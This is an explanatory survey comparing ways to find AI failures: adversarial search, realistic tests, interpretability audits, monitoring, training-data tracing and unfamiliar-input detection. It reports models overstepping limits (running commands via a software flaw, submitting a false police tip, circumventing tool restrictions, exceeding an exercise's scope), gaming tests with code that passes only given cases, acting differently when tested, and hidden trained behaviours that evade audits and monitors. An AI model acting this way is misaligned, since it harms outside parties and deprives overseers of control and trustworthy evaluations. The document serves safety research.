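The evidence is mixed. In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions became rarer, but the models also became better at recognising tests, which may partly explain the improvement.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect of awareness more directly. The study measured how much a model's own values bias its answers, then added a note to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of a test. The bias fell sharply in almost all the models. This also suggests that the models had not already suspected a test, since the note would have made little difference if they had.

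Other studies found weaker effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one team found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) confirmed evaluation awareness in experiments on 37 open models, and likewise argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model can also look worse than it is if it misbehaves because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

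Adversarial training can make the problem worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training often taught a model with a planted trigger to hide its behaviour better, which would happen if the model learned to tell the real trigger from imitations.

### More realistic tests

Developers can make tests harder to recognise, as Anthropic did when it rewrote Petri's scenarios. In 2025 Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed building tests from real conversations. They remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one, so the user's messages are all real.

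The rest of the conversation still contains another model's replies, which affect how real it looks. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that models of every family rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, even with the last nine messages replaced. Realistic tests also can't include a trigger that the testers can't produce.

Hubinger suggested instead using a model only on inputs that its own internal representation of training would predict. This filter would block the factors of RSA-2048. But developers would first have to extract that representation, and they couldn't use the model in unfamiliar situations.

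### Looking inside the model

Developers who can see a model's activations may not need to produce the trigger. A condition can affect a model's behaviour only if the model can check for it, so in principle the check should be visible inside the model even if the condition has never been met.

Reading and adjusting a model's activations have given encouraging results on planted behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a simple classifier that read a model's activations predicted whether a planted trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99. In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

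In both cases, researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. A trigger that arose naturally could be harder to recognise. Adjusting activations can also damage a model. One model that Heidari and colleagues studied returned empty replies when they pushed its activations too far. Mishra and colleagues showed that the adjusted state may also be one that no prompt would produce.

### Must a competent failure use machinery from training?

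Christiano gave a more general reason for optimism in 2018. Training makes a network capable only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the network that never does anything on those data can't become intelligent. A malign failure, in which the model competently pursues the wrong goal, requires intelligence. It must therefore use parts of the network that were also active in training, under conditions that led to good behaviour.

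If this is right, a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 should in some sense be checking for them throughout training, and never finding them. Developers could look for that check in the model's activity on ordinary training data, without knowing the factors. The argument doesn't cover benign failures, because a model can be confused without being intelligent. It also doesn't cover the flaws described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which someone builds into the network, so they don't have to develop through training.

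Rohin Shah, who later led the *Goal Misgeneralization* paper, doubted that this could provide a guarantee. Developers would have to know that their tools reveal every possible failure in a form they can understand, and he thought they probably couldn't know this. He also objected that the argument seemed to assume that AI systems generalise poorly outside their training data. Christiano replied that it assumes only that the intelligent parts of a model do something during training, whatever they can do elsewhere. Shah accepted this, but it doesn't answer his first doubt.

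Hubinger describes a further difficulty: a model might have no plan to deceive anyone during training, but form one later, when it has more information or more time to think. It would use the same general reasoning as in training, so Christiano's claim would still hold. But developers who examined the model's activity during training would find only ordinary reasoning, with no check for a trigger and no sign of the plan it would later produce.

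## How does adversarial search compare with other ways of finding failures?

An adversary has to produce an input, or at least an internal state, on which the target model fails. Other methods rely on inputs from real users, examine the model's activations, or start from its training data. The methods differ in what developers must know in advance, what access they need, which failures they can find, and what they can conclude if they find none.

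### Fixed tests on data from elsewhere

Developers can test a model on data that differ from its training data for ordinary reasons, such as coming from another hospital or a later year. Unlike in adversarial search, nobody selects these inputs to make the model fail. WILDS, a benchmark from 2020, collects ten such datasets, including tissue scans from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras. In all ten, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the shifted data.

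Even a barely noticeable shift in the data can lower accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images.

Testing a model on data with a realistic shift requires only the model's outputs and the correct labels. It also measures how often the model fails under that shift, which an adversarial search doesn't. But developers have to know which shift to test, and a good result on one shift is weak evidence that the model will do well on another.

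In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, which included natural shifts and artificial changes such as noise and adversarial examples. Robustness to the artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main method that did help with natural shifts, but the gains were small. A network that resists tiny changes to a photograph can therefore still do badly on photographs from a new source, so developers who care about both problems have to test for each.

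### Replaying and monitoring real use

Developers can also rerun a model on recorded conversations, as Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed. Developers then don't have to guess what users will write, but they need access to the records, and future users may write about other things.

Recorded conversations also make it less likely that the model will recognise the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, this text suggested that Claude was aware of being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

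Monitoring checks what the model does while people are using it. The inputs come from real use, so they can include triggers that no tester could have produced. But a failure may do harm before anyone notices it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several such failures from the company's own tests and its staff's use of Claude. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects on the outside world.

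In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July, where it was marked as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took even longer to find an older incident, one of the four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's first scan had missed it because the AI agent searching for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them.

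The company's later scan of about 481 million transcripts passed only 2% of them on to Claude for review. Large-scale monitoring usually needs a first stage like this that uses little compute, but the second stage can't find anything the first one discards. If each stage catches 90% of the failures that reach it, the two together catch 81%.

People who read what a model did can also notice a failure they weren't looking for. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skill in an exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. An adversary searching for harmful replies to chat messages would not have found this.

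If a monitor reliably recognised failures, a long period of deployment without any would directly put an upper bound on the failure rate in real use. But the bound would hold only while people kept using the model in the same way, and developers rarely know what share of failures their monitor catches.

That share may be falling. Many monitors read a model's output and written reasoning, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that they may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

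### Audits with a known answer

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. To test whether their tools help, they can plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score replies during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the aim. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of this access from the teams' skill.

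Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained some models on conversations showing the behaviour and others on documents describing it.

The researchers then used adversarial training to stop the models from confessing. A program searched for prompts that made a model admit its hidden behaviour, and the model learned to answer them without admitting it. A stronger version also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

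An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets included one other tool. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses, and a judge counted the audit as successful if any guess was right. The table gives success rates for some of the sets.

| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
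| Chat and generated passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated prompts for the model to write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and generated openings that the model's reply must follow | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's activations. In each one, a second language model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor received all the results. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, because the auditor rarely used them or used them badly.

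Tools that read or changed activations helped the auditor with some models. On models that had learned from documents and gone through the weaker training against confessions, they raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had gone through the stronger training, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

This was partly because the tools produced misleading evidence. Models whose activations had been shifted towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor then investigated those faults. Petri's reports drew attention to self-preservation and other dramatic possibilities that its standard scenarios cover. With the reports, the auditor found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without them, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

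The adversarial training made the audits harder. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and gone through the stronger adversarial training. All 56 models still showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. Training against the prompts that revealed a problem had hidden the problem, so developers who train on a search's results may make later searches less informative.

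Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them changes only a small part of what happens inside a model. A more capable auditor might make better use of the tools. However, the judge in the experiment knew the right answer, while developers in a real audit would have to work out whether any of the auditor's ten guesses was true.

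### Using activations to decide what to test

Interpretability can suggest which inputs to try, even when it doesn't reveal the whole answer. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws regulating AI, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate, often interpretable features, raised this to 8. It showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Two of the tools based on generated prompts did better, with 15 successes out of 16.

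An auditor can also fail to use a clue. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The same tool found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic's newer tool works. It trains two language models together. The first receives an activation h, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description z. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training reduces

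average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

where r(z) is the reconstruction and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the guess has an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the description accounts for 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%, of the variation. The trained systems reached 60% to 80%.

Anthropic tested the tool on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. Auditing agents with the tool identified the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data used to plant it. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The tool clearly helped with a hard task, but the agents still missed the aim in at least 85% of attempts, so an audit that finds nothing offers little reassurance.

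Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, when a text is about a dynasty, the description may name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Readers can check such details against the text, but not claims about the model's unstated reasoning. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and seek independent confirmation.

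A description can be false and still allow accurate reconstruction, because the two language models could learn a private code. Training begins with ordinary summaries written by another model, which encourages readable descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study of a small Qwen model, replaced these summaries with implausible texts. The resulting system reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the normal version, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

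In December 2026, Lindsey reported that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the growing need to investigate why models had misbehaved, as in the cybersecurity incidents. The company's products already use monitors based on translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether current interpretability methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

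### Tracing a failure to the training data

Once a search has found a failure, developers can look for its cause in the training data. Murray and colleagues, who developed the search method SURF, built a companion tool called TURF to do this. They applied it to Tülu 3, whose training data is public.

TURF first prepares the data. For each training example, a language model writes ten short descriptions of the prompt and ten of the reply. A program then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. Given a prompt on which the model failed, the tool proceeds as follows:

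1. A language model describes the faulty reply and selects the features most responsible for the failure.
2. The program finds the 1,000 descriptions of training replies that are most similar to those features.
3. It counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among the corresponding training examples.
4. It checks which groups the failing prompt belongs to. The one with the highest count gives the suspected trigger.

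For example, SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted code. TURF linked this to formal, elaborate vocabulary, which occurred in 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, with 85% of those uses in a single programming dataset.

A tiny part of the training data can cause a failure. Tülu 3 sometimes named its own developer, Ai2, as the maker of other companies' models. TURF traced this to examples about the model's own identity, which made up only 220 of the 940,000 training examples. A random sample of 1,000 would most likely have contained none of them.

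These matches are correlations, so the researchers also changed the data and trained new models. About 250 examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. But Tülu 3 had also learned to reject true ones, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The new models rejected fewer true claims when the researchers removed examples of rejected false claims or added examples of accepted true ones. In every case, the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

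The 250 examples belonged to a set of about 11,000 prompts that taught the model more generally to challenge its users. Leaving out the whole set reduced unjustified rejections further, so the failure depended partly on how different groups of examples combined. Adversarial training would respond to the failures an adversary found by adding correctly answered questions. Another option is to remove the examples that caused the failures, but this requires tracing the failures to those examples.

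Knowledge of the training data can also suggest new tests. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts used LaTeX, a notation for formatting formulas, and 65% of replies used a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes made up the package's output. When the researchers added LaTeX formatting to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

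In another test, the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of a dataset that mostly called for one-word answers. Tülu 3 then wrote 70% less on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a model trained on different data was hardly affected. An adversary could have found these effects by trial and error, but the researchers used the training data to decide what to test.

Interpretability can also help trace a failure to the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this clue to find faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language.

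TURF needs the training data, which most developers keep secret, and a failure that someone has already found. Murray and colleagues traced failures only to examples used for supervised learning, although later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned from them. Tracing is less useful when the problem is missing data. For the mouse that runs to the corner, it would lead to thousands of training mazes with nothing wrong in any of them.

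### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A system can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs during use, before it acts on them. A detector scores how unusual each input is, based on the input itself, the model's activations or how evenly the model spreads probability across its options. If the score exceeds a threshold, a person or a more reliable system takes over.

Suppose a detector flags 1% of familiar tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and that 100 of the next 10,000 tasks are unfamiliar. It will interrupt the supervisor for help 99 times unnecessarily and 60 times with good reason, and it will miss the other 40 unfamiliar tasks. Lowering the detector's threshold would let fewer unfamiliar tasks through but interrupt the supervisor more often.

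Tu Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They tried several rules for deciding when the agent should hand control to a supervisor. The agent consistently did better when it could ask for help. But under the rules based on its internal state, it usually asked only after it had made its mistake.

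Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. In training, the agent could collect the coin without detecting it, so a detector that relied on the agent's activations did not register a moved coin as unusual. A detector that examines the screen independently of the agent might register the change, but it might also flag a new background that doesn't affect the game.

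Low confidence is an unreliable warning sign for the same reason. A network that relies on a shortcut can be confident whenever the shortcut gives a clear answer. For example, the mouse's network can choose the route to the corner with high confidence even when the cheese is elsewhere.

Unlike the others, this method doesn't require developers to find the failure before deployment. It can prevent harm from a situation nobody anticipated if the detector flags the situation as unusual and help arrives in time. A car approaching an obstacle can't wait for help, though an agent halfway through a long task often can.

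### Blind spots the methods share

Using several methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Adversarial search can find rare failures but can't measure how common they are. Monitoring covers ordinary use but may detect a rare failure only after it has done damage. Interpretability can lead researchers to a hypothesis they wouldn't have formed using the other two methods, which they can then confirm by prompting the model.

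But SURF, TURF, the auditors in *AuditBench* and Anthropic's scans of its transcripts all rely on language models to describe or judge text. If those models classify a harmful action as normal, several checks that seem independent will all miss it. One way to discover such a gap is to have people review a random sample, including cases no tool has flagged.

A capable model that conceals its aims would be a problem for most of these methods, because it could behave well in tests, leave its plans out of its written reasoning and avoid actions that a monitor would flag. Tools that read activations don't depend on the model's cooperation, but researchers have tested them mainly on behaviours planted in models. When such a tool produces a description of a suspicion the model hasn't expressed, researchers have no known answer to check it against.

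The table compares these methods with adversarial search and certificates.

| Method | Needed in advance | Access | Failures it can find | Meaning of an empty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial search | A definition of failure and a range of inputs to search | Outputs, sometimes parameters | Failures the adversary can trigger, even very rare ones | Weak evidence, unless the search reliably finds similar known failures |
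| Certificates | A precisely defined set of inputs | Parameters, or many outputs for randomised smoothing | None directly, because a missing certificate doesn't prove a failure | No conclusion without a certificate; with one, the stated guarantee holds |
| Fixed tests on shifted data | The shift to test, with correct answers | Outputs | Fairly common failures under that shift | An upper limit on the failure rate under that shift only |
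| Replayed use | Records of past use and a definition of failure | Outputs and users' data | Failures in situations that have already occurred | An upper limit for similar use, if the judge is reliable |
| Monitoring | Signs of failure to look for | Records of real use, sometimes activations | Failures that occur in use and that the monitor recognises | An upper limit for continued similar use, if the monitor is reliable |
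| Interpretability | Some idea of which internal signs matter | Activations or parameters | Behaviour that leaves a recognisable internal sign | Weak evidence, because current tools often miss even planted behaviour |
| Tracing to training data | A known failure | Training data | The cause of that failure, and sometimes related failures | The cause may be missing data or another stage of training |
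| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Examples of familiar inputs, and someone able to help | Inputs, outputs or activations | Situations that look unusual to the detector | Weak evidence, because the detector may ignore the feature that changed |
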